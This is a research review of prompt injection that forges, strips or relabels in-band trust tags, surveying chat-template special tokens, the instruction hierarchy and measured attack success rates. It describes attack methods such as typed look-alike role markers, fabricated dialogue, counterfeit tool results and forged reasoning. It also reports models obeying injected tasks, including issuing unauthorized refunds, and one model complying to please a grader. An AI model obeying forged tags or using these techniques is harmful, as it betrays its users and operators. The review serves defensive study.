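# Forging and Stripping In-Band Trust Tags Through Prompt Injection

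## What trust tags are and why they can be forged

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses a next step and calls tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a calendar. Much of what it reads comes from people who are neither its user nor its operator. To keep the sources apart, agents and the software around them label text, for example as a message from the user, a passage from a web page or a step the user has approved. A trust tag is any label that marks who wrote a piece of text or how far a reader may trust it.

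Most trust tags appear in the same text as the content they describe, so anyone who can write the content can also write a tag. A model that copies or summarises the content can also drop or change the tag. Prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source changes what a model does against the wishes of its user or operator, can exploit both weaknesses.

### How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

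A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, not as separate messages, and all it does is continue that sequence. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

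The conversion follows a chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with each model. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or system) and content. The template joins the messages into one sequence and adds role markers, which show who is speaking in each message. The markers differ between models, even those built on the same base. Hugging Face describes two such models, where one template marks the start and end of each user message and the other puts the speaker's role before every turn. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. To get a reply, the template usually adds the marker that opens an assistant message, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

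If role markers were ordinary text, anyone whose words reach the model could type them. A web page could contain the characters that open a user's message, and they would be converted into the same tokens as a real boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry back to the creation of ChatGPT and describes the remedy that modern templates share. These templates mark boundaries with special tokens, which are vocabulary items that only the software can insert. When a user or a web page supplies the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them into several ordinary tokens, as it would any other string, so the model receives different numbers even though the text looks the same on a screen.

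This makes it possible to identify the source of any passage exactly, by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the network design behind current language models) needs only two layers to do this. The input therefore always contains the information that exposes a typed look-alike, but a model doesn't have to use it. In ordinary training conversations, the wording of a message, the look of its surroundings and the real special token nearly always indicate the same source, so a model that relies on wording or looks does about as well as one that relies on the special token. With a typed look-alike, these cues conflict, and models often read it as a real boundary.

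The protection also depends on correct set-up. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that tokenizers may parse special tokens in the input string, turning typed characters into the real marker. Even a model that followed the exact rule would then go wrong. Improvised delimiters, such as a row of quotation marks around a web page, have no special token. As Willison wrote in 2023, any difference between delimited text and other text is "flattened down to that sequence of integers".

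### Roles, the instruction hierarchy and indirect prompt injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material that an application would later fetch, such as a web page or an email. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on systems that included Bing's chat. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, since a fetched document reaches the model as text, just as a request does. They also noted that an injection could outlast the conversation if the application saved retrieved documents to memory.

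In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often gave an application developer's system message no more priority than text from users and third parties. They proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, and user messages should outrank tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking on examples where instructions from different levels conflicted. The target response was typically the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. The model was to ignore every instruction it found in web content.

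The ranking is still in use, in a more detailed form. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Tool messages, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, but a higher level can give them some. For example, a user who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August revision of the document and mention no change to roles or to the order of authority. Other vendors' documents are similar at the lowest level. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, places web pages, tool outputs, messages from sub-agents and automatically extracted memories in the tier with no authority, though vendors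 rank the assistant's own turns differently.

Models learn this hierarchy imperfectly in training. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), further training raised a small model's score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95. Each training task paired an instruction from a higher role with a conflicting one from a lower role, and the model had to rank the two. A forged role marker interferes earlier, when the model works out which role a passage has. Edelman and colleagues describe such an attack as one that exploits the hierarchy instead of bypassing it. If so, even ranking roles perfectly doesn't protect a model, because it will obey a web page that it has mistaken for its user.

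Even a genuine role marker shows only which channel a message came through, not who wrote the words in it. OpenAI defines a role as the source of a message, and the application sets it, never the model. But the user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model, and developers may send "assistant" messages that no assistant generated. A user may also paste in a whole article without noticing an instruction at the end.

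### In-band tags and platform records

An in-band tag is a trust tag carried in the same text as the content it describes, so whoever writes the content can also write the tag. A platform record is an origin field that the surrounding software, called the harness, keeps outside the text, where neither the model nor an outsider can write it. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory, so it is well placed to record which tool delivered which passage.

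Email has both an in-band sender tag and an authenticated sender. The in-band tag is the sender that a mail program displays, which comes from a header in the message. MITRE's *Social Engineering*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that attackers modify this header to pose as someone else. The authenticated sender depends on a check by the receiving server. Under *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026), the server takes the domain in the displayed address and tests whether a separate authentication mechanism has validated that domain or one under the same organisation. Because the server runs this test itself, a sender cannot pass it by writing a pass result into the message.

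Herr and Levine point out that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use for this message, and is not a judgement of the message itself. The check does not cover the human-readable name beside the address, so a stranger can put a familiar name in front of their own authenticated address. Platform records in agents have the same limits. A record that a passage arrived through the browser tool is good evidence of the channel, but it does not show that the passage is true or that the names in it are genuine.

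Each message's role is recorded in two places. In the application's message list, the role is a field separate from the content, and it works as a platform record as long as outsiders cannot set it. The chat template also writes the role into the token stream, where an attacker can imitate it by typing similar text. This doesn't change the message list, so software that checks the list before permitting an action will still get the correct role, even if the model, which reads only the token stream, gets it wrong.

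### Forging, stripping and relabelling

Role markers cover whole messages, while a source tag identifies where a particular passage of incoming text within a message comes from. Examples include the site name above a search result, the sender line of a fetched email, and a notice from the harness that the next block is untrusted. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in a dedicated block where one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON or XML. JSON and XML both require escaping, which means rewriting certain characters so that the content can't close its own container.

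Models write some trust labels on their own output, such as citations, notes in memory about where information came from, and statements that the user has approved something. Special tokens don't help here, because the model writes these labels as ordinary text, and they are only as accurate as the model was when it wrote them. Readers may still trust them. Greshake and colleagues already suspected in 2023 that models that cite their sources would lead users to rely too heavily on the answers.

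Three operations can corrupt these tags. Forging means writing a false trust tag into untrusted text. Stripping means causing a model to drop a true tag when it copies, summarises or answers from a text. Relabelling means causing a model to replace a true tag with a false one. Any of the three can lead to laundering, in which untrusted content is credited to a more trusted source.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a club's web page, which says that Thursday's meeting has moved to Tuesday. The harness delivers the page with a correct source tag naming the site. The agent saves a note, and when it reads the note a week later, it mistakes the new date for something the user said. This mistake could have come about in several ways.

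In one of them, the page forges a tag by presenting the news as a statement by the user, and the agent copies the passage into its notes word for word. The false tag was on the page before the model read it, and the model added nothing false. If the agent also copies the name of the site, the note contains two contradictory tags, and the outcome depends on which one a later reader relies on.

The page may instead make no claim about who is speaking, and just contain wording that leads the agent to save a note that the meeting is on Tuesday, with no source. Nothing in this note is false, but if most of the agent's notes record what the user has said, an entry with no origin looks like one more of them. This is stripping, and it needs no forged tag. An agent that was simply being brief would have produced the same note without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention similar accidents,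 in which search chatbots blurred the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources without any adversarial prompting.

Relabelling has occurred if the agent receives the page under its true tag, but text on the page gets the agent to write that the user reported the change. The model writes the false tag, so the page need not contain a fake role marker, and a filter that searches the page for one might find nothing.

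The operations can also combine. The page may carry a forged user marker that the agent takes as real, so the agent writes in its own words that the user moved the meeting. The forgery in the incoming text has then caused a relabelling in the outgoing note. If the user had instead read the page and told the agent the new date, a note crediting the user would be correct, and none of the three operations would have occurred, even though the information came from the same website.

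If a harness tracked each note's origin, it would store the same entry in every variant with an attacker, recording that the agent wrote the note after the browser tool returned that page. The entry would not show whether the meeting had moved.

### What studies count as success

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Each study defines that goal in its own way, so the rate can measure any of at least four outcomes.

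The model may believe the false tag. If asked who moved the meeting, the agent then answers that the user did. In one set of experiments, Edelman and colleagues measure this belief directly by giving a model a conversation with misleading cues and asking who sent a certain message. The model may also copy the false tag into its output, so that a note, summary or reply credits the user. A true tag may be lost, so that the note gives the date but not the website it came from. Finally, the agent may act, by changing the calendar or writing to the other members.

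None of these guarantees the others. An agent might repeat a forged tag only to warn the user about it. It might omit the website from its note but still name it correctly when asked a minute later, because the page is still in its input. It might change the calendar knowing that the news came from the club's site, because it judged the site reliable. Belief without action is common enough to distort results, since a model that would refuse a task from its real user will also refuse it when a forged tag attributes it to the user. Edelman and colleagues therefore also issue the same tasks as genuine user requests in one of their agent tests, and compare how often the agent carries them out in each case.

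The formal definition that Damianakis and Psounis adopt judges an attack only by the model's final response. They divide the model's input into the system prompt (*s*), the user's own message (*u*) and segments of data such as retrieved documents and tool outputs (together *d*). The attacker places a text *x* in *u* (direct injection) or in one of the segments of *d* (indirect injection), and succeeds if a judge finds that the response *R* meets the attacker's objective *O* in violation of the application's rules or the user's intent. The definition does not consider what the model took *x* to be. If the objective was to change a date in the calendar, and the agent leaves the calendar alone but saves a note attributing the new date to the user, the attack counts as a failure even though the note stays in memory, where the agent can read it in the next session.

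## Forged role markers and fake system messages: how often they work

Published tests of forged markers use different comparisons, so their success rates mean different things. Some researchers compare a forged message with the same instruction in plain text, some with the same request from the real user, and some with the same characters turned into real special tokens.

### Kinds of imitation

The PIAtlas classification of Damianakis and Psounis sorts injected text into six classes according to its construction. One class, structural spoofing, covers text that imitates the format in which a conversation reaches the model. It has five techniques:

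- Delimiters are plain role labels or section dividers that look like the start of someone else's message.
- Control tokens are typed look-alikes of the special tokens in a chat template.
- Structured-data disguise uses markup or data fields to present text as system data, configuration or a notice to the model.
- Fabricated dialogue consists of invented turns, such as a request from the user or a reply from the assistant.
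- Counterfeit tool results imitate the output of a tool, or a document that a search has retrieved.

A fake status notice counts as structured-data disguise if a tag labels it as a notice, and as a counterfeit tool result if it is made to look like tool output. Structural spoofing refers only to the form of an attack. A stranger who claims to be the user's boss through a fake role label is using structural spoofing, while the same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering. Many attacks combine the two.

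Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing in 35% of 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. They also found it in 76% of a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. These figures measure how often attackers use structural spoofing, not how often it works. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their objective. Structural spoofing also appears in five of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, including a data leak through Slack's AI assistant that involved a fake error message.

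### What forged markers add to plain text

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) used two standard benchmarks to send agents the same malicious instruction with and without forged role markers. In InjecAgent, an agent reads one poisoned tool response, and the attack succeeds if it then calls the attacker's tool. In AgentDojo, the agent works through a complete task over several steps, and the attack succeeds only if it does everything the attacker asked.

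The plain version put the instruction after a sentence telling the model to ignore everything before it. The forged version kept this wording and added role markers imitating the target model's chat template. Across six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), the average attack success rate on AgentDojo was 5.18% for the plain version and 32.05% for the forged one. On InjecAgent, the rates were 15.13% and 45.90%.

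The increase varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points for Grok-2, but by 57.3 points for GLM-4.5, which had never followed the plain injection. Chang and colleagues suspect that forged markers carry less authority with Grok-2 because its template has only light separators between roles. On AgentDojo, the smallest increase for any model was 13.2 points.

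In a second version, the attacker's instruction came at the end of an invented conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agreed that the action was necessary. On InjecAgent, these conversations succeeded in an average of 7.7% of cases as plain text and 52.3% with forged markers. On AgentDojo, the averages were 20.0% and 39.0%. Persuasion had some effect by itself there, but adding the markers nearly doubled the success rate.

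The forgeries also disrupted the work users had asked for. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack, 50.9% under the plain attack and 28.3% when the same attack included forged markers.

Chang and colleagues did not know the real templates of the closed models they tested, so they borrowed markers from seven open-model templates. Averaged over the seven, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 17.7% for GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 24.6% for Grok-3, but fell from 8.2% to 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On InjecAgent, the average rose for all three models. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know a model's template, though a borrowed one may not help.

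### A forged user compared with the real one

A plain-text comparison shows only what the markers add. To measure how close the forgery comes to a real request, Edelman and colleagues also had the real user issue the attacker's tasks. They tested six closed models, all newer than those in the ChatInject study, on AgentDojo's workspace tasks.

For each model, the experiment used more than a hundred random pairs of tasks, one for the user and one for the attacker. In the control runs, the user asked for the first task and, once the agent had finished it, asked for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task. The attacker's task arrived inside a tool result, in a forged continuation of the conversation that imitated the template's markers and a user's request. The tool result never contained a real special token.

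| Model | Injection (forged user asks) | Control (real user asks) | Injection as a share of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The last column divides the injection rate by the control rate. For Claude Opus 4.8 this is 22.0 / 34.8, or about 0.63, so the agent carried out the attacker's tasks 63% as often for a forged user as for the real one. The 78% of injections that failed doesn't measure how often the model spotted a forgery, because the agent also failed to carry out 65% of these tasks when the real user asked for them.

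Raw rates also make some models look more different than they are. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the forged user about twice as often as Opus 4.8 did, yet the two have almost the same ratio, because Sonnet 5 was more willing to do these tasks in general. Claude Opus 5 looks safer than Sonnet 5 on the raw rate, 29.7% against 43.2%, but it followed forged and real users at about the same rate. A ratio above 100% would mean that a model follows forged users more readily than real ones. Edelman and colleagues doubt that this is true of Opus 5, because 100% is within the margin of error.

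The ratio measures the effect of impersonation and doesn't show how dangerous the attacks are overall. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower ratio than Opus 5 but carried out the attacker's tasks about twice as often, which matters more to someone whose mailbox could be attacked. Both numbers are needed, but most studies of prompt injection give only the raw rate.

Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler testbed, whose results depend less on the model's willingness to do a task. It has 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and any of them can serve as the user's task or the attacker's. Each task requires one lookup and then one action. No two tasks in the same setting require the same action, so an agent can't complete the attacker's task by accident while doing the user's. Without an attack, every model chose the correct action more than 95% of the time.

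With forged messages in the lookup result, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task in 100% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 72.5%, but its ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo suggests that this resistance depends on the setting. Opus 5's 29.7% on AgentDojo, compared with 100% here, shows how much a success rate depends on what the attacker asks for. Some of the testbed's tasks, such as wiring money to an outside account or forwarding a private document, are still plainly harmful when a stranger requests them.

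### Tools that escape their output

In their main AgentDojo test, Edelman and colleagues let the attacker put any text into a tool result and passed it to the model unaltered. AgentDojo is stricter by default, converting tool results to the data format YAML and escaping characters in the process. Other tools may filter out suspicious characters. The ratios in the table therefore describe how the models handle forged text that reaches them intact, and a deployed agent may have more protection.

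To see how much this mattered, they repeated the test on two models, using JSON instead of YAML and escaping line breaks and quotation marks in the injected text. With YAML, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's tasks in 49.6% of injection runs and 57.3% of control runs, a ratio of 86.6%, and the attack did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. With escaped JSON, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Each of the three ratios has a 95% confidence interval between 16 and 20 points wide, so the differences among them mean little.

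Escaping stopped the attack in one combination of model and format but left it largely effective in the other three. Escaping protects programs that parse the JSON, but a language model reads the characters directly, and a forged user message is still readable after a few characters change.

Edelman and colleagues also found that AgentDojo's default test software is itself open to injection. For more than 60% of task pairs, they could make an attack succeed before the agent had done anything. They excluded such attacks from their results.

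### Deleting only the markers

Comparing a forged user with a real one leaves unclear how much of the effect comes from the markers and how much from the request. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, examined this directly in a small test of Claude Opus 5 and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. In his test, the user asks about the weather, and the tool result contains the forecast followed by an instruction to reply with a meaningless code phrase.

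Opus 5 never gave the code phrase when the instruction appeared in the tool result as plain text, and always gave it when the same instruction came in a real user message. When forged delimiters surrounded the instruction in the tool result, it complied in 33% of trials with one delimiter style and 83% with another. When Fisher deleted the delimiters and left everything else unchanged, the rate returned to 0%.

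Each condition had only six trials. The two forged versions succeeded two and five times, and the plain instructions never succeeded. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, but five against none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the delimiters made no difference. The 0% doesn't show that Opus 5 is immune to plain instructions, because a true success rate of more than a third could produce six failures in a row without much bad luck. The result is good evidence that delimiters alone can change what this model does, but six trials are too few to estimate reliably how often they do.

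The code phrase is also a weakness because it makes the trials look like a test. In the wider series, which covered 42 models and just over 5,000 trials, one model identified the text as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials but complied in 39. Fisher concluded from its written reasoning that it was trying to guess what the grader wanted. A compliance rate measured this way therefore partly reflects the model's guess about the test.

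Another of Fisher's scenarios had a more realistic goal, a $500 refund. The injected text was in a support ticket, and the agent handling the ticket could issue refunds. Sixteen of the larger models issued 34 such refunds in 144 trials. They issued the refund in 24 of 48 trials when the text was written as a calm system note, compared with 1 of 48 when it was a polite aside. The two versions differed in more than the label, so this comparison, unlike the delimiter test, does not isolate the effect of the forged marker.

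### Typed look-alikes and real special tokens

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker loses by having only typed look-alikes. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models on their own servers, which let them control how the tokenizer treated a forged marker. They gave each model the same characters twice, once with the markers as real special tokens and once as ordinary tokens. A third version used plain words as role labels, with no template markers. The table gives the success rates on InjecAgent for attacks meant to make the model call a harmful tool, with 400 cases per model.

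| Model | Real special tokens | Typed look-alikes | Plain-word labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

A typed look-alike uses more tokens than the real marker, and the extra tokens might weaken the attack. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control that kept the real markers but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool response until the total length matched. For GLM-4.5, the attack success rate was 71.1% in the control and 11.1% with the look-alike, so the real tokens had an advantage of 60.0 points. Across this attack type and a second one that steals data, the advantage was 39 to 66 points for Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.1 points on one attack type and 0.5 on the other. On AgentDojo, it was 7 to 10 points for two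 Qwen3 models.

Edelman and colleagues reply that even recent models, including closed ones, remain vulnerable to look-alike markers when the attacker implements the forgery correctly. Their results are compatible with those of Zhan and colleagues, because an attack that gets weaker when its markers are no longer real tokens, as it usually does, can still make a model take the forged text for the user's. The two studies also use different models and different forged text, and Zhan and colleagues exclude hosted models because an outsider can send those only text.

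Zhan and colleagues searched through more than a hundred alternative spellings for each model, none using a real special token. The best one came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the strongest attack that could use real tokens. A weak result with one fixed look-alike can therefore understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

ChatInject cannot settle the disagreement. In a side experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the letters in their forged markers with similar-looking Unicode characters, and success on AgentDojo fell to exactly the plain attack's rates, from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% for GPT-oss. As Zhan and colleagues point out, the substitution changed both the characters and the tokens, so either could explain the drop.

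*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested five open-weight models on simple text-processing tasks in which the user's text contained an instruction to output a certain string. On average, the models followed the instruction in 62.4% of cases when nothing introduced it, in 92.8% when it came after a forged turn boundary made of ordinary tokens, and in 99.9% when the boundary used real tokens. The forged boundary in ordinary tokens added about 30 points, and using real tokens added only 7 more. With a second, differently worded instruction, real tokens gave no advantage over ordinary ones.

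Look-alikes already succeed almost every time in these tests, so real tokens can't raise the rates much. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data. With that sentence in place, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 4% of the time with the plain instruction, 50.0% with the look-alike boundary and 98.3% with the real one. For Ministral-3-8B, the rates were 0%, 23.3% and 99.0%. The sentence had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B and stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B. How much real tokens matter therefore depends on the model and on whether the prompt contains a defense such as this sentence.

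In the same study, forged system messages without the extra sentence succeeded less often on average with real tokens (46.9%) than with ordinary ones (68.0%). The rate with real tokens ranged from 0% for Ministral-3-8B to 100% for two other models, so the average predicts little about any particular model. Yang and colleagues could test fake tool results on only two models. These succeeded in 33.1% of cases with real tokens and 7.4% without, and nearly all of the difference came from one model.

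Someone attacking a self-hosted model may not need look-alike markers. Yang and colleagues audited the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models and found that, by default, all of them turned a marker typed in a user's message into the real special token. The figures for real tokens therefore apply to self-hosted models with this default. Only the look-alike figures apply to a hosted model whose vendor reliably splits typed markers into ordinary tokens. Outsiders can't measure how much protection the splitting gives, because they would need to send the model real special tokens.

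## Why models believe a forged marker

Typed look-alikes can fool a model even when only the software can insert real special tokens. The real tokens always make it possible to work out who sent each passage, but a model trained on a huge number of conversations may still not learn to rely on them. Nothing in ordinary training conversations rewards it for preferring special tokens to the other cues that identify a sender.

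### A secure rule and an insecure one that fit the same data

Whether outsiders can insert special tokens depends on the set-up. Yang and colleagues found that self-hosted models commonly turn typed markers into special tokens by default. The usual remedy is a tokenizer option that splits typed markers into ordinary tokens, but Zhan and colleagues found that it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. In 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, markers used for tool calls and tool output aren't declared special, so the option leaves them whole. If a tokenizer splits every typed marker, outsiders can't produce a real one.

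Edelman and colleagues prove that the true role can then be computed, by constructing a two-layer transformer that always finds it. A transformer works by attention, in which each position in the text gives weights to earlier positions and averages what it reads there. In the first layer of this construction, every token reads the token just before it and records whether that was a real start-of-message marker or a look-alike. In the second layer, the position where the model is writing its reply gives each earlier position *j* a score, which in simplified form is:

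score(*j*) = *κ* · *j* + *β* · (role(*j*) + real(*j*) + *η* · fake(*j*))

Here role(*j*) is 1 if token *j* is the word "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The value of real(*j*) is close to 1 if a real start marker comes just before token *j*, and fake(*j*) is close to 1 if a look-alike does. The term *κ* · *j* raises the score of later positions, but *β* is so large that position only breaks ties. The model treats the role word with the highest score as the sender of the message it is answering.

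The number *η*, between 0 and 1, sets how much a look-alike marker counts. If *η* is 0, a role word after a real marker scores about 2*β* and everything else scores at most about *β*, so the model identifies the true sender whatever an attacker has typed. If *η* is 1, a role word after a look-alike also scores about 2*β*. The model then uses the attacker's role word because the forged marker, which sits inside the genuine message, comes after the genuine marker.

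In a conversation without look-alikes, fake(*j*) is 0 everywhere, so *η* doesn't affect anything the network computes. The secure and insecure versions therefore behave identically, and training on such conversations can't favour either one.

With other weights, the same network can identify the sender from wording instead of markers. It scores each word *x* by log(P(*x* | user) / P(*x* | tool)), which is positive for words more common in users' messages than in tool output, and averages the scores over nearby text. This also identifies the sender with high probability if the two kinds of message differ enough. Edelman and colleagues therefore describe role forgery as a failure of generalisation, because a model can be almost perfect on data like its training data and still use a rule that fails on unusual inputs. They don't prove which rule training will select, so experiments are needed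 to find out.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

A model can resist an attack because it identifies the instruction as coming from a source without authority, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages with rules about what to refuse and user requests that broke those rules. They also added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rules. The sentence was in the user's message in some trials, where it had no authority, and in the system message in others, where it did.

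The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message, compared with 100% and 74% for the original GPT-3.5. The training had made the model less sensitive to roles, but it would still have scored almost perfectly on a security test that puts attacks only in user messages.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see what such models learn instead. In each example, the user's text could be read as either an instruction or material to work on, and the correct answer treated it as material. Resistance to four sets of attacks rose from 0–10% to 33–90%. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs barely changed. The model had learned which kinds of task usually come in system messages and carried out those tasks wherever they appeared.

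Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to between 72% and 96%, but exposed another shortcut, in which the model gave priority to whatever was closest to the start of the input. When harmless general sentences came before the real instruction, performance on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Adding blank filler tokens or changing only the position numbers that the model uses to locate each token also weakened the instruction, so the wording of the added sentences can't be the whole cause.

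Wang and colleagues suspect that role markers are too weak a signal, because few pretraining texts contain chat markers, while every text has a beginning. Training the model's representations of the markers changed resistance by at most five percentage points on any set of attacks, for either of two models. Both models were small and the study covered only system and user roles, so the specific shortcuts it found may not carry over to current agents.

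### Text that sounds like its sender

For tool output, the most detailed evidence comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They call it role confusion when a model internally represents text as coming from the wrong role. They measure it with a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates each token's role from the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token).

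The probe was a classifier trained to tell from the model's activations which role tag surrounded a token. Its training data was web text with no obvious speaker. The same passages appeared inside each of five tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues then used the probe on text whose style conflicted with its tags. In a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. They also tested four models on 200 real conversations, moving users' messages into tool tags. The average probability of "user" had been between 84% and 100%, depending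 on the model, and fell by only 3 to 12 points, to between 76% and 88%, so the tags had some effect but style mattered far more.

To test whether this confusion changes behaviour, the researchers forged the target model's reasoning. They had a separate model write fake reasoning that imitated the target's style and justified a harmful request, then added it to the user's message. Across six OpenAI models, attack success on a benchmark of 313 harmful requests rose from between 0% and 4% to an average of about 60%. When a model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target's reasoning, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

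The quality of the argument made little difference, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewording also lowered the probe's average probability of "reasoning" for the forgeries from 79% to 29%. The average for the model's genuine reasoning was 68%. Over 626 attempts with original and reworded forgeries, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest probabilities to 90% in the group with the highest.

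The rewording test is good evidence that style causes the confusion, because the argument stayed the same. The evidence is less direct for the more common attack, in which a web page contains a command that falsely appears to come from the user. Users don't share one style that a researcher could remove, so Ye and colleagues varied the text around a fixed command to upload a secret file. They wrote 212 framings, some of which just stated who the text came from, hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and used the probe to measure only the command.

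In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the probe gave the lowest probability of "user" to 70% in the group where it gave the highest. Only 24% of framings attributed the command to the user, but they made up the entire top 5% ranked by that probability. But a framing could raise both the probe reading and the success rate without one causing the other. A model might read the claim, conclude that the user probably wants the file uploaded, and also represent the command as more like a user's. The link remained after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each framing claimed, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

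Two outside researchers, Gupta and Tembey (2026), found the same link on two newer open-weight models, though it was weak on one of them. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they adapted the role probe to both models and tested each with 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs. They measured how well the probe separated injections from harmless inputs on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the probe scored 0.822 for successful injections and 0.631 for failed ones. The scores were closer on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, at 0.802 and 0.757.

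Measuring how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task distinguished successful injections better on both models (0.949 and 0.887), so role confusion is probably only part of what makes an injection work. Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system messages instead of user messages, and their attacks were not limited to impersonation, so the comparison isn't a strict replication.

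### Style alone, or style and structure

Ye and colleagues conclude that models perceive the source of text "from how it sounds, not its labeled role". Edelman and colleagues argue that models use cues from both the content of a message and the structure around it, including forged structure. They tested this by asking models directly who had said what.

In the "Who said what" test, the researchers give the model a complete conversation and pick a few words that occur in it only once. They ask the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result and compare its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The model isn't given a task, so its tendency to carry out tasks can't affect the result.

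To test misleading content, they merged several consecutive messages from real agent conversations into one, with no markers in between, so that a passage in the middle had the wording of one role but belonged to another. To test misleading structure, they filled every message with random web text, so that the wording gave no clue to the role, and put forged markers inside a message. They tried several styles of forged marker on each model and reported the most effective.

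Forged structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with forged structure. The test used the most effective marker for each model, which makes structure look stronger than a random marker would. This may explain part of the Gemini result, but it can't explain the GPT-5.4 result. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they word the question and that a model may use different cues in other contexts. The test is therefore better evidence that both kinds of cue matter than that either model has a fixed preference.

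Style can't explain why forged markers work even when the surrounding text is random web text. It also can't explain the gap Zhan and colleagues measured between real special tokens and typed look-alikes, because the text was identical in both versions. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version favored the real marker over the look-alike more strongly than the base model did, so training on conversations does teach models something about special tokens.

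Real special tokens and look-alike markers may work in different ways. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, the success rate of look-alike attacks fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks with real special tokens succeeded slightly more often than before. They interpret this to mean that a real token signals a new turn immediately, whereas the model has to infer the turn from the text when it sees a look-alike.

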